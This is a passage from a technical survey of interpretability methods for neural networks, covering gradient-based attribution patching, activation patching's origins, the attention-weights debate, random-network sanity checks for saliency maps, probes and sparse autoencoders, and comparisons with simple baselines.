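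| Verb agreement ("keys … are") | Large gain; the plain method's circuits failed completely below 1,000 connections |
| Category of a word ("diamonds" → "gems") | Large gain; with 2,000 connections, 1 against about 0.5 |

The verb agreement result shows how a few wrong scores can ruin a circuit. The plain method included many attention heads but none of the connections that carry input to them. When the researchers removed these heads, nothing was left of the circuits with 100 and 200 connections. The other methods gave a high score to the connection from the input words to the first feedforward layer, which the circuit needs.

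Averaging the gradients helped mainly by ranking the few most important connections correctly. The new scores correlated better with the results of real patching than the old ones did, but their errors were not consistently smaller. One likely reason is that the averaging follows a path between the input words, while the formula multiplies by a difference in internal activations. The scores are guaranteed to add up to the total change only if the path and the difference concern the same quantity. At about the same time, Samuel Marks and colleagues blended the internal activations themselves, which is closer to the original method. Hanna and colleagues found that this took longer and performed about equally well.

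Hanna and colleagues also criticise how circuit researchers had judged success. Earlier studies had checked whether an automatic method recovered the components people had found by hand, and the plain gradient method did well on that test. They found that the method's circuit could share most of its components with a reference circuit and still be unfaithful. Their circuits for word categories and capital cities had a node overlap of 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1. The category circuit scored 0.61 on the capital-city task, but the capital-city circuit scored only 0.2 on the category task. Measuring overlap with a hand-made circuit is much like measuring agreement with human annotators in ERASER, since both compare an explanation with what people expected instead of testing it on the model.

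### Whether the saturation lesson was carried over

The citations give different answers for different papers.

| Work | Treatment of flat gradients | Credit to earlier attribution research |
|---|---|---|
| Nanda | Warns that saturation can hide important parts | Calls integrated gradients a favourite method but doesn't mention it as a remedy |
| Kramár and colleagues | Recalculate attention weights exactly | Cite papers on pruning, but neither Sundararajan nor Shrikumar |
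| Hanna and colleagues | Average the gradients | Take both the diagnosis and the remedy from Sundararajan |

Hanna's paper clearly carried the lesson over, but it belongs to the NLP side if papers are classified by their lead authors' backgrounds. Hanna had published at BlackboxNLP in 2021 and wrote the paper with Belinkov. So NLP researchers who had taken up circuits made the explicit transfer, with some help from the mechanistic interpretability community, since they thank Nanda for suggesting comparisons.

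The DeepMind paper is harder to classify. It makes the same diagnosis as the 2017 work without citing it, which might suggest that the team rediscovered the problem. Someone who knows the shape of a softmax curve could work it out without reading about it. But Nanda knew integrated gradients and had written that it would transfer easily to a model's internals, so the idea may have come from there. Either way, the team's remedy was new, and it suits attention better than a general average because it exactly calculates the step that causes the problem.

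Later circuit papers treat the lesson as common knowledge. *EAP-GP* (2025) proposes another remedy for saturation. It describes integrated gradients as a method from explainable AI and credits Sundararajan's 2017 paper. *Beyond Patching* (November 2026) calls saturation a "known failure mode" of edge attribution patching and credits the same paper for the construction that mitigates it.

### A benchmark for finding circuits

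By 2025 there were enough competing methods that researchers needed a common test. *MIB* (Mueller et al., 2025) introduced one with four tasks and five language models. One track tests whether a method can find the components and connections that carry out a task. The other tests whether it can find where a model stores a particular variable, such as an intermediate result in a calculation.

For the first track, a method either scores every part of the model or supplies nine circuits of increasing size, from at most 0.1% of the connections to at most 50%. The evaluators ablate everything outside each circuit and calculate the share of the full model's performance that remains. Two measures summarise the results across sizes:

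CPR = area under the curve of performance against circuit size

CMD = area between that curve and the full model's performance

A high CPR means the circuits do the task well, and a low CMD means they behave like the model. A circuit that reaches 120% of the model's performance improves CPR but worsens CMD, because it departs from the model by 20 percentage points. BlackboxNLP's *Shared Task* (2025), the call for entries to a competition based on the benchmark, says that earlier evaluations often mixed up these two goals. Scores above 100% for the "Mary" and "John" circuit had already shown why the distinction matters.

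Gradient-based attribution was among the best methods on the first track, along with methods that use optimisation to learn which parts to keep. Because the tests relied on interventions, circuit researchers had good reason to use the gradient methods they had once defined their field against. Distributed alignment search did best on the second track. It uses labelled examples to learn one or a few directions that a researcher can swap between two runs to change the output as a hypothesis predicts. Directions from sparse autoencoders did no better than individual neurons.

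The competition kept its final test data private. According to Arad and colleagues, three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track. The largest gains came from combining the scores of several methods and from filtering out components whose effect on the model's behaviour was unstable. One team entered two methods in the other track and made significant gains, partly by allowing a non-linear mapping from activations to variables. With so few entrants, the competition is better evidence that the existing methods could be improved than that these additions are the best available.

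### The several origins of activation patching

Much of the work behind the method that all these gradients approximate was academic. Jesse Vig and colleagues published a version of it in 2020 in a study of gender bias. For example, a model might continue "The nurse said that" with "she". The researchers replaced the profession with "man", recorded how the model's internal parts responded, and inserted those responses into the original run one part at a time. A part that moved the prediction towards "he" carried some of the bias. They took the idea from causal mediation analysis, which separates a cause's direct effect from its effect through intermediate steps. Kramár and colleagues trace that analysis to work on causal inference by James Robins and Sander Greenland in 1992 and Judea Pearl in 2001.

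Atticus Geiger arrived at the same operation independently. He started from the theory behind causal abstraction and wanted to find out whether networks had learned particular logical relations between sentences. By the team's own account, they learned of Vig's paper before publishing theirs later in 2020 and cited it extensively. The rediscovery came within months, from academics who read and published in the same field. The two groups started from different theories and at first gave the method different names.

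Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced a third version in 2022. They added random noise to the words that name a subject, such as "The Eiffel Tower", so that the model could no longer recall a fact about it. Then they restored individual activations from the run without noise to see which ones let the model recall the fact again.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists "interchange intervention", "causal tracing" and "resample ablation" among the technique's other names. The first term is Geiger's and the second Meng's. Someone who searched for only one of these names could easily miss papers that use the others.

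The names can also refer to experiments that test different things. Nanda uses "causal tracing" for inserting an activation from the original run into the altered one, which tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the answer. "Resample ablation" inserts an activation from the altered run into the original one, which tests whether the activation it replaces is necessary. If either of two activations, A or B, can produce the answer alone, causal tracing identifies both, but resample ablation identifies neither because the remaining one still produces the answer. If the answer requires A and B together, resample ablation identifies both and causal tracing identifies neither.

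Nanda's popular guide credited the technique to Meng, but in the attribution patching post Nanda names Vig's study as the earliest work of the kind. Nanda also reports first learning of the technique from Meng's paper, which probably explains why the guide credited Meng.

### The dispute over attention weights

Attention seems to offer a simpler explanation than gradients do, because a head's weights add up to 1 and can be read as a measure of each word's importance. In 2019 Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace challenged this practice in "Attention is not Explanation". They mainly tested recurrent networks with a single attention layer, on text classification, question answering and deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

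In "Attention is not Explanation" (2019), Jain and Wallace first compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance, gradients and the change in the output after deleting the word. The measures often agreed only weakly. In a second test, they kept the rest of the trained network fixed and either shuffled the attention weights at random or searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that would still give nearly the same prediction. In many cases they found such weights. They argued that if a network would have classified a review as negative whether it attended to "terrible" or to "the", a picture of its attention to "terrible" doesn't explain the classification.

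Sarah Wiegreffe, who later co-wrote both the history of the two communities and the MIB paper, replied that year with Yuval Pinter in "Attention is not not Explanation". They first checked whether the networks needed attention. On some of the datasets, a network that gave every word the same weight did about as well as one that had learned its weights. Experiments that change the weights on those datasets therefore provide little evidence about attention in networks that depend on it.

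Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected to how Jain and Wallace had constructed their alternative attention weights. A trained network produces its attention weights with the same parameters that produce everything else, but Jain and Wallace had chosen the alternatives separately for each text, so there might be no single network that could generate them all. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained complete networks to imitate the original's predictions while using different attention, and found this harder on some datasets. They also fed fixed attention weights to a simple classifier that looked at each word without its context. The original weights helped the classifier more than the adversarial ones did, so they evidently contained information about which words mattered.

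Neither paper settled the question for every model. Jain and Wallace showed that attention weights can look convincing without determining the output, so they shouldn't be treated as faithful by default. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that an explanation isn't false just because another is possible, and that the answer depends on the model, the task and what the reader wants from an explanation.

The second test has another problem. In a recurrent network, the activation at each word contains information about its neighbours, so attention to "the" may supply almost the same information as attention to "terrible" in the next position. An unchanged prediction would then reflect redundancy between the two positions.

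### Where a head looks and what it copies

In 2020 Goro Kobayashi and colleagues pointed out that the weights are only half of the calculation. A head first transforms the list of numbers at each position and then multiplies the result by the weight. Leaving out a constant term, the output at position *i* is

output(*i*) = sum over *j* of weight(*i*, *j*) × *W* *x*(*j*)

where *x*(*j*) is the list at position *j* and *W* is a fixed table of numbers that determines what the head takes from it. Kobayashi and colleagues proposed measuring the length of each complete term in the sum. Suppose a head puts 0.9 of its attention on a punctuation mark whose transformed list has length 0.1, and 0.1 on "incredible", whose transformed list has length 5. The contributions are 0.09 and 0.5, so the word with little attention contributes more than five times as much.

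In BERT, many heads put much of their attention on the markers that separate sentences, which had puzzled researchers, but the transformed vectors at those markers were short and added little to the output. In a translation model, combining attention weights with vector length matched words to their translations better than the weights alone. Length is an incomplete measure, since two large contributions can point in opposite directions and cancel, and later layers may not use what a head adds.

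Anthropic's 2021 article on transformer circuits used the same division. One part of a head, its queries and keys, determines which tokens the head attends to. The other part determines what the head copies from those tokens and how this affects the output. The article studied this second part separately, as an operation with a direction as well as a size. For example, researchers can test whether a head that attends to a name raises that name's score. The division follows directly from the definition of attention, so the resemblance to Kobayashi's measure isn't evidence of borrowing.

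Splitting a head in this way answers part of Jain and Wallace's objection. A large weight on an uninformative position no longer counts as an explanation, because the researcher must also show that the head copies something from that position that affects the output. Researchers can't show this from the weights alone, so those who study circuits use attention patterns to form a hypothesis, as Wang and colleagues did with the heads that copy "Mary", and then test it by replacing or removing the heads. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that Wang and colleagues' paper and others like it still present attention patterns as maps of important input words.

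Nanda described experiments that separate where an attention head looks from what it copies. A researcher can swap the attention weights between runs and leave the copied content unchanged, which tests only the effect of where the head looks. The new weights come from the same model's run on a real sentence, so this avoids the problem of weights that no network would produce. Combining them with the old content may still be unnatural.

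A quicker variant needs no second prompt. It multiplies each attention weight by its gradient, which is gradient times input applied to attention, to estimate the effect of setting that weight to zero. On the "Mary" and "John" task, many heads put large weights on irrelevant words, but the gradients there were small, so the scores were low. Scores were high for many of the heads already known to matter. Without a second prompt for comparison, however, a high score may belong to a connection that helps the model predict some name, rather than one that selects "Mary".

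Even a tested attention pattern identifies only a position in the text, and by the later layers each position also contains information from earlier positions. In the film example, a reader who treated attention as a measure of word importance would credit the second "movie", a neutral noun, for sentiment that earlier heads had collected there. By 2020, NLP researchers had addressed this problem with methods that trace attention back through the layers, including one by Samira Abnar and Willem Zuidema. Circuit researchers address it by patching the earlier heads as well.

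Interventions also don't show whether a head does the same thing elsewhere. Nanda gives the example of a head in the circuit that a small four-layer model uses to complete Python documentation. The head works as an induction head in one part of the circuit and attends to the previous token in another. With a narrower set of prompts, only one of these patterns might have appeared, and an intervention would have confirmed that pattern.

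## Random-network controls in both literatures

In a random-network control, researchers repeat an analysis on a network with the same architecture but random weights, then compare the results. If the two explanations look alike, the explanation of the trained network is weak evidence about what that network learned in training. Neither community's written criteria for a good explanation included this control, but researchers in both have used it since 2018, and most kinds of method have failed some form of it.

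### Saliency maps of a scrambled network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, applied the control to image classifiers. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, a network trained to recognise objects in photographs, with random ones in 17 steps, starting at the output and moving back towards the input. After each step they recomputed the saliency maps for the same photographs. If a map depends on what the network has learned, it should change as the weights are randomised.

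The maps from the plain gradient changed when layers were randomized, as did those from GradCAM, which scores regions of the image from the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values during the backward pass, returned almost the same map however many layers were random. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that uses no model.

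Gradient times input and integrated gradients, the two attribution formulas that circuit researchers later adapted, gave a mixed result. The outline of the bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers had become random, and the ranking of pixels by the size of their scores stayed similar. The signs of the scores became unrelated to the original ones almost as soon as the top layers changed. A small example shows why. Suppose four pixels have the values 0, 0, 5 and 4:

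| | Gradient | Input × gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.2, −0.1, 0.3, −0.2 | 0, 0, 1.5, −0.8 |
| Random network | −0.3, 0.1, −0.2, 0.4 | 0, 0, −1.0, 1.6 |

Both networks highlight the last two pixels, because the first two are black and anything multiplied by zero is zero. Someone who looks only at which pixels are highlighted sees the shape of the input and may mistake it for the network's reasoning.

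In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks to more than 95% accuracy on the shuffled labels. Such a network can only memorise the labels, and it does no better than guessing on new images. Guided backpropagation still assigned positive relevance to most of a handwritten digit, so a reader could easily have mistaken its map for a sensible explanation.

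A method that fails these tests can't help anyone debug a model. Passing them is only weak evidence that a method works, since a map can change with the weights and still misrepresent the computation. But *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that other factors can confound the tests, which are meant to measure the model's causal effect on the map. If a picture shows one object on an empty background, the maps of a trained and a random network may both highlight the object because there is nothing else to highlight. On tasks constructed to avoid such confounding, guided backpropagation did as well as the plain gradient. The images may therefore partly explain why guided backpropagation failed the original tests.

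### Probes on untrained encoders

NLP researchers had published a similar result for probes five months before the saliency paper. In *What you can cram into a single vector* (2018), Alexis Conneau and colleagues studied encoders, networks that compress a sentence into one list of numbers. They trained probes to recover properties of the sentence from that list, such as its tense or whether one of its words had been replaced. One encoder was an untrained recurrent network, and the probes did very well on it.

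Conneau and colleagues gave two reasons for the untrained network's results. The network took pretrained word vectors as input, which already contain much information about each word. It then multiplied them by the same random matrix at every step, which left a trace of each word's position. In the task of detecting replaced words, a probe on this network correctly flagged an altered sentence that human judges had accepted as normal.

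John Wieting and Douwe Kiela followed this up in *No Training Required* (2019), comparing several random encoders with two trained ones, InferSent and SkipThought, on the same probing tasks. One kind of random recurrent network came close to InferSent on many of them, though SkipThought generally beat both. The random encoders did best on tasks that depend on particular words, such as identifying the tense or whether the subject is singular. A random encoder that ignored word order also did well on these tasks, which is how Wieting and Kiela could recognise them. The results suggest that we can learn little about an encoder's training from a high probing score for tense, and more from a high score on a task that word vectors can't solve.

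*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) examined models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Probes recovered linguistic properties that this task didn't require, and much of that information came from the pretrained word vectors rather than from training on the task. Even in artificial datasets where a property occurred as random noise, the models encoded it well above chance. Ravichander and colleagues concluded that probing experiments need careful controls. John Hewitt and Percy Liang had proposed a related control in 2019, which trains the same probe on arbitrary labels.

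### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic included a random-network control in their 2023 work on sparse autoencoders, a method they called dictionary learning. They shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in a one-layer transformer and trained an autoencoder on the scrambled network's activations. Many of the autoencoder's directions responded to a single token, such as "file" or "nature". Others responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts such as computer code, and the team couldn't make much sense of these. They concluded that training had given the activations a richer structure than the text alone provides.

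The team also had evidence from the model's output. When they switched off a direction that responded to DNA sequences, the model became worse at predicting the next letters of such sequences. An autoencoder learns only from the activations, without access to what later parts of the model do with them. So although the direction itself might have been an artefact of the text, its matching effect on the output had to come from the model.

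Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, repeated the control on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three random ones:

- the model as it was before any training
- the trained model with every weight redrawn at random, keeping the mean and variance of each weight matrix
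- the same, but with the trained word embeddings left in place

A further comparison used the trained model but replaced its token embeddings with noise, drawn anew each time a token occurred.

The team scored the autoencoders by sampling 100 directions from each. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model read texts that activated a direction and proposed a label for it. Llama then used the label to judge whether marked tokens in new texts activated the direction. Scores were near chance when fresh noise replaced the embeddings. The random networks scored much closer to the trained model, and at the largest model size their curves overlapped with the trained model's. The gap was wider at 70 million parameters, which fits the Anthropic team's success in telling a trained one-layer model from a scrambled one.

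Such a score can hide the fact that a direction with an abstract-sounding label responds to one string of letters. One direction from a fully random network responded to the token "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The Llama model described it as nouns for people or entities that possess something or have authority over it.

Heap and colleagues could separate the trained networks from the random ones by measuring how widely each direction's activation spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew from layer to layer, while in random ones the directions stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Only the trained model had directions that responded to many different tokens and still matched their labels. The team therefore concluded that the scores were at fault and did not claim that autoencoders learn nothing from trained models. They changed the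 paper's title accordingly, removing an earlier claim that SAEs "can interpret randomly initialized transformers". A very small autoencoder also supports the change, since it reconstructed activations badly but got about the same interpretability score as a good one.

Random networks can look interpretable because they preserve structure in their input. Suppose each word's vector *x* is a sum of a few active features *z*, combined through a fixed matrix *D*. A random layer multiplies *x* by a random matrix *W*:

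*x* = *D* *z*, so *W* *x* = (*W* *D*) *z*

The output is still a sum of the same few features, now pointing in different directions, so an autoencoder can look for them there too. Real layers also contain non-linear steps, and in small experiments a random two-layer network even made word vectors easier to describe with a few directions. The team couldn't say how much of the effect in transformers comes from preserving structure and how much from adding it. In chess, by contrast, Adam Karvonen and colleagues found in 2024 that SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. A knight fork depends on several pieces at once, so it can't be identified from any single input token.

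*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), by Korznikov and colleagues, kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. The partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 when a classifier predicted a property from a few directions, and 0.73 against 0.72 when the researchers edited the model's behaviour. The last comparison is the most damaging to sparse autoencoders because it uses interventions, so an automatic labeller that gives high scores too easily can't explain the result.

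### Several perfect explanations of one network

Interventions were supposed to protect circuits research from this kind of error. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether they single out one explanation. They used networks small enough to check every candidate. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There is more than one way to compute it:

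(*a* or *b*) and not (*a* and *b*)

(*a* and not *b*) or (*b* and not *a*)

If both inputs are 1, both brackets in the first formula are 1 and both brackets in the second are 0. The formulas always give the same answer but reach it through different steps, so at most one should describe what a given set of neurons does.

Méloux and colleagues first listed the parts of the network that could compute XOR on their own. Many did so without error, and a given circuit could validly be read as several different sequences of logic gates. They then started from two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that matched the intermediate steps. Each algorithm reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy in more than one place. A researcher who stopped at the first perfect match would not have known that an incompatible one existed. These networks are tiny, and the result doesn't show how many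 rival explanations a language model has. But the usual methods for large models can't check every candidate, so they are less likely to find the rivals.

To test whether a network implements an algorithm using causal abstraction, researchers need a map between the algorithm's variables and the network's activations. Distributed alignment search uses a rotation, which is linear, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible map. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without a limit on the map, and under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm.

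The two main assumptions suggest why. The first is that different inputs always produce different activations, so the activations still determine the input. A powerful enough map can therefore recover the input, compute the value of any variable in any algorithm and store it separately. The second is that every possible output has some activation that produces it. After a swap, the map can therefore return an activation that makes the network give the answer the algorithm requires, and the researcher credits the network with a computation that the map performs.

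Using non-linear maps, Sutter and colleagues matched the algorithm for the "Mary" and "John" task to randomly initialised language models with 100% accuracy. They also matched it to the smallest trained Pythia models, which can't do the task. In another task, earlier work with linear maps had found the first layer easier to match than later ones, but this pattern disappeared with more powerful maps. More encouragingly, as training progressed, a simpler map was enough for a perfect match, so the map's complexity contains information about learning. However, the team knows no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

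### The dead salmon and the proposed test

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper by Maxime Méloux and colleagues, brings these results together. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the scan whose activity predicted the emotional situations. The neuroscientists had made a very large number of comparisons without correcting for chance, and published the result as a warning.

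The paper's demonstration replaces the salmon with a BERT model that has random weights. The researchers gave it 300 film reviews and averaged each review's activations over all its words. They then tested the main directions of variation in every layer for a correlation with sentiment. Several directions passed the usual significance threshold, as about 5 in 100 should by chance, and a correction for multiple tests would remove them. A probe also classified the reviews better than chance. The correction doesn't help there, because the random network retains information about sentiment from the reviews, though it would be a mistake to conclude that the network computed that information.

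*Dead Salmons* divides the deeper problem into two kinds. In underspecification, several explanations fit the researcher's observations equally well. This mainly affects probes, attribution and SAEs, and the remedy is to allow fewer explanations, for example by using simpler probes. In overdetermination, the network itself may contain several mechanisms that would each produce the behaviour alone. This mainly affects ablation and circuit finding, and researchers need a wider range of interventions to address it.

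The paper illustrates overdetermination with two neurons, A and B, that both copy an input *X*, which is either 0 or 1. The output is 1 if either neuron is 1. If a researcher ablates B by setting it to 0, A alone still gives the right output, so A looks like a complete circuit. B looks complete for the same reason, and preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help because each has one neuron. The researcher can rule out B alone by setting A to 1 when *X* is 0, because the network then outputs 1 while the circuit containing only B predicts 0. Only the circuit with both neurons predicts the result of every such intervention. In a large network, researchers don't know in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate circuits.

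Against false discoveries, the paper proposes a statistical test. The researcher applies the method to the trained network and to *B* random ones, and calculates

*p* = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) ÷ (*B* + 1)

Suppose a probe on a trained network classifies 82% of 1,000 balanced film reviews correctly. That is 32 percentage points, or about 20 standard errors, above the 50% expected from guessing. The researcher then trains the same kind of probe on 20 random networks. Their average is 79%, and four of them reach 82% or more, so *p* = (1 + 4) ÷ 21, or about 0.24. The trained network's 3-point lead over the random average could easily be luck. Most of the score comes from words such as "awful" that remain recognisable after passing through random layers.

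The paper ran the test on three real tasks, with 100 random networks for each.

| Property and model | Compared with a simple baseline | Compared with random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews, BERT | Every layer far above guessing | No layer distinguishable, though later layers did relatively better |
| Parts of speech, BERT | Highest scores in the middle layers | Only the middle layers higher |
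| Location of places, Pythia with 160 million parameters | Word embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation | Final layers clearly higher; random layers fell to about 38% |

BERT may have learned something about sentiment despite the sentiment result. Individual words largely reveal a film review's sentiment, and 1,000 reviews may be too few to detect a modest improvement. For the third task, the random networks kept the trained word embeddings, so the comparison measures only what the later layers add. A comparison with fully random networks would also have included what the embeddings had learned. The paper recommends that researchers report which kind of random network they used, because the two comparisons measure different things.

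### What random networks retain, and what generalises

One reply to all these results is that random networks aren't empty. For a single linear layer this is easy to prove. Suppose a probe can read a property from the input *x* by computing *v* · *x*, and a random layer turns *x* into *W* *x*. If *W* is invertible, as a random square matrix almost always is, a probe on the output can use a different list of weights, *u*, and get exactly the same answer:

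*u* · (*W* *x*) = *v* · *x*, where *u* = (*W*⁻¹)ᵀ *v*

A probe that succeeds on a random network is therefore often right about what the activations contain. Heap and colleagues make the same point about SAEs, which may faithfully describe the simple computation that a random network performs. Success on a random network does count against the claim that training produced the structure. Testing that claim requires measuring the difference between the trained and random networks, as *Dead Salmons* also argues.

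Christopher Potts, who worked on causal abstraction with Geiger and Icard, gives another reply in the notes to *Methodological disaster zone*, a song from June 2026 that mocks both SAEs and causal methods. Potts concedes that a powerful search of a large network will almost certainly find directions that match nearly any target, but thinks the best defence is to test the result on new kinds of cases. For example, a researcher might use one set of sentences to find the direction that carries a name, then swap it in sentences with a different structure. Potts reports that the group has used random baselines since its first work on distributed alignment search in 2023, and that the structure it finds in random networks "fails to generalize in any meaningful way".

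This is a short summary by someone whose own method is in question, although it refers to comparisons in three published papers. Potts admits that if researchers use every relevant example in the search, they have the strongest evidence that the structure is there but no new cases left to test it on. Potts also thinks that even a hard generalisation test can't answer the proof by Sutter and colleagues. Generalisation is therefore a good answer to the random-network problem for linear maps, but researchers who use unrestricted maps still need a reason to prefer one limit on complexity to another.

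Structure that passes a random-network control may still not matter. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that distributed alignment search can find illusory structure in trained networks, and Potts's group replied that the structure was real. Potts now grants that an intervention may open a pathway that no input could activate, which he compares in the notes to a person who could sing beautiful arias, but only in impossible circumstances.

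### Which researchers knew of the earlier controls

The citations show two lines of descent with a common origin in vision research.

| Work | Method | Earlier work on random networks that it cites |
|---|---|---|
| Conneau and colleagues | Probes | A study of untrained image networks |
| Adebayo and colleagues | Saliency maps | The same study, and a 2016 paper on probes |
| Heap and colleagues | SAEs | The saliency paper and the Anthropic control, but none of these probing studies |
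| Sutter and colleagues | Causal abstraction | The 2018 probing paper, on whether networks must store information linearly |
| *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* | All of these | Both the saliency and the probing papers |

The general lesson reached SAE research through vision rather than NLP, since Heap and colleagues credit the saliency paper for the control. Their main finding about random transformers, that the directions mostly track single tokens, closely resembles what Wieting and Kiela had found for random encoders six years earlier. No evidence shows whether the team knew that work or rediscovered the result. In causal abstraction, researchers from NLP brought the lesson with them. Potts's group came from NLP, and Tiago Pimentel, a co-author of the non-linear maps paper, had published on probes at ACL in 2020.

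There is better evidence that mechanistic interpretability researchers used random-network controls inconsistently than that they were unaware of them. The Anthropic team ran the control on a one-layer model in 2023, yet in 2025 Heap and colleagues still recommended making random baselines routine. NLP researchers were also inconsistent. Ravichander and colleagues called for controls two years after the first result on untrained encoders, and in 2026 BlackboxNLP invited participants in its Reproducibility Challenge to add random baselines to published work.

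For probes, the control takes too little compute to justify skipping it. *Dead Salmons* points out that it requires no retraining of the language model and that 20 random networks are enough to reach *p* < 0.05. SAEs need more compute because each random network needs its own autoencoder. Potts estimates that reproducing Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs, would cost more than $200,000 in training compute alone, so few groups could repeat a project of that size on even one random network.

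## Comparisons with simple baselines

Comparison with a random network helps researchers estimate how much of a result comes from training. They also need to know whether an elaborate method is more informative than a simple one. NLP researchers asked this about their own probes in 2018 and 2019. In mechanistic interpretability, calls to compare sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with simple baselines became common only in early 2025, after more than a year in which papers mostly compared SAEs with each other.

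### Arbitrary labels for probes

A probe with high accuracy may have read a property from the model's activations, or it may have learned the task itself from the labels it was given. To separate the two, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave probes a second task that they could solve only by memorising. Each word in the vocabulary received a random label and kept it in every sentence. In the part-of-speech version, "movie" might count as an adverb wherever it occurs, and "enjoyed" as a pronoun. The model can't have learned these labels in training, so a probe that predicts them must have recognised each word and memorised its label. Hewitt and Liang defined

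selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the arbitrary labels

They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018, with 45 part-of-speech tags.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Arbitrary labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

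The first two probes are almost equally accurate on real tags, but the second can also memorise most of the arbitrary ones, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Cutthe hidden layer to 10 units, and the probe became much more selective with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, then the most popular way to keep probes simple, didn't reliably help.

Accuracy and selectivity also ranked layers differently. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The probe may have been more accurate on the first layer only because it could identify individual words more easily there.

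Other NLP researchers accepted the need for a control but disputed this one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb, while in the control task it always has the same label. The best strategy for the control task is therefore memorisation, which makes the task a poor match for a real linguistic one. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly a probe can encode the labels, so that a probe's complexity counts against it. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), selectivity was misleading. A probe that works by prompting the language model reached 74.48% on arbitrary labels, only 19.80 points below its score on real tags. This gap made it the least selective probe in the study, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that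 success on arbitrary labels must come from the probe alone.

### Early comparisons for sparse codes

Sparse autoencoders reached NLP long before they became popular in mechanistic interpretability. *SPINE* (2017) trained one on word vectors from word2vec and a similar program, GloVe. It tested whether people could interpret the new dimensions with an intrusion test, in which crowd workers try to spot the word that doesn't belong among several that score high on one dimension. It also tested how useful the new vectors were on a range of ordinary language tasks. Both evaluations used only existing word vectors as baselines.

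*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reviewed earlier work and found that most SAE papers of 2023 and 2024 relied on indirect measures, such as how accurately an SAE reconstructs activations when it may use only a certain number of directions. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues improved on prevailing training methods by such measures in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). Other SAEs are the right baseline for a claim about training SAEs, but comparing against them can't show whether any SAE is useful. Good reconstruction is weak evidence of usefulness. On artificial data with known features, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found that three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of the features while explaining about 71% of the variance.

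In one practical test, Adam Karvonen and colleagues found that when labelled data were scarce, SAEs beat the alternatives at stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for text patterns. Eoin Farrell and colleagues found SAEs less effective than baselines at removing knowledge about bioweapons. Maheep Chaudhary and Atticus Geiger found that SAE directions separated geographic facts less well than single neurons did. The last two results, both from 2024, were the only negative ones on practical tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues knew of.

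In October 2024, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported that SAEs slightly outperformed ordinary probes at detecting biology-related misuse. They used a single dataset, and Kantamneni's team later questioned their baseline.

### Probes on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues chose probing because it has practical uses and because they expected SAEs to help. If an SAE direction corresponds to a concept, a classifier built on a few such directions should need less data and pick up fewer accidental patterns. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether a named athlete plays basketball. They ran their main experiments on Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model, and repeated the core ones on Llama-3.1-8B.

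For each task, they ran the model on the text and saved the activation at the last token. For the SAE probe, they selected the 16 or 128 SAE directions whose average strength differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, to them. The baselines used the activation directly and were logistic regression, regression on the main directions of variation, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

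Someone who tries many SAEs and reports the best test score for each task will sometimes beat a baseline by luck. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues picked the method with the best score on separate validation data for each task, once from the baselines alone and once from the baselines plus the SAE probes. They then compared the test scores of the two choices. If the SAE probes help, the second choice should score higher.

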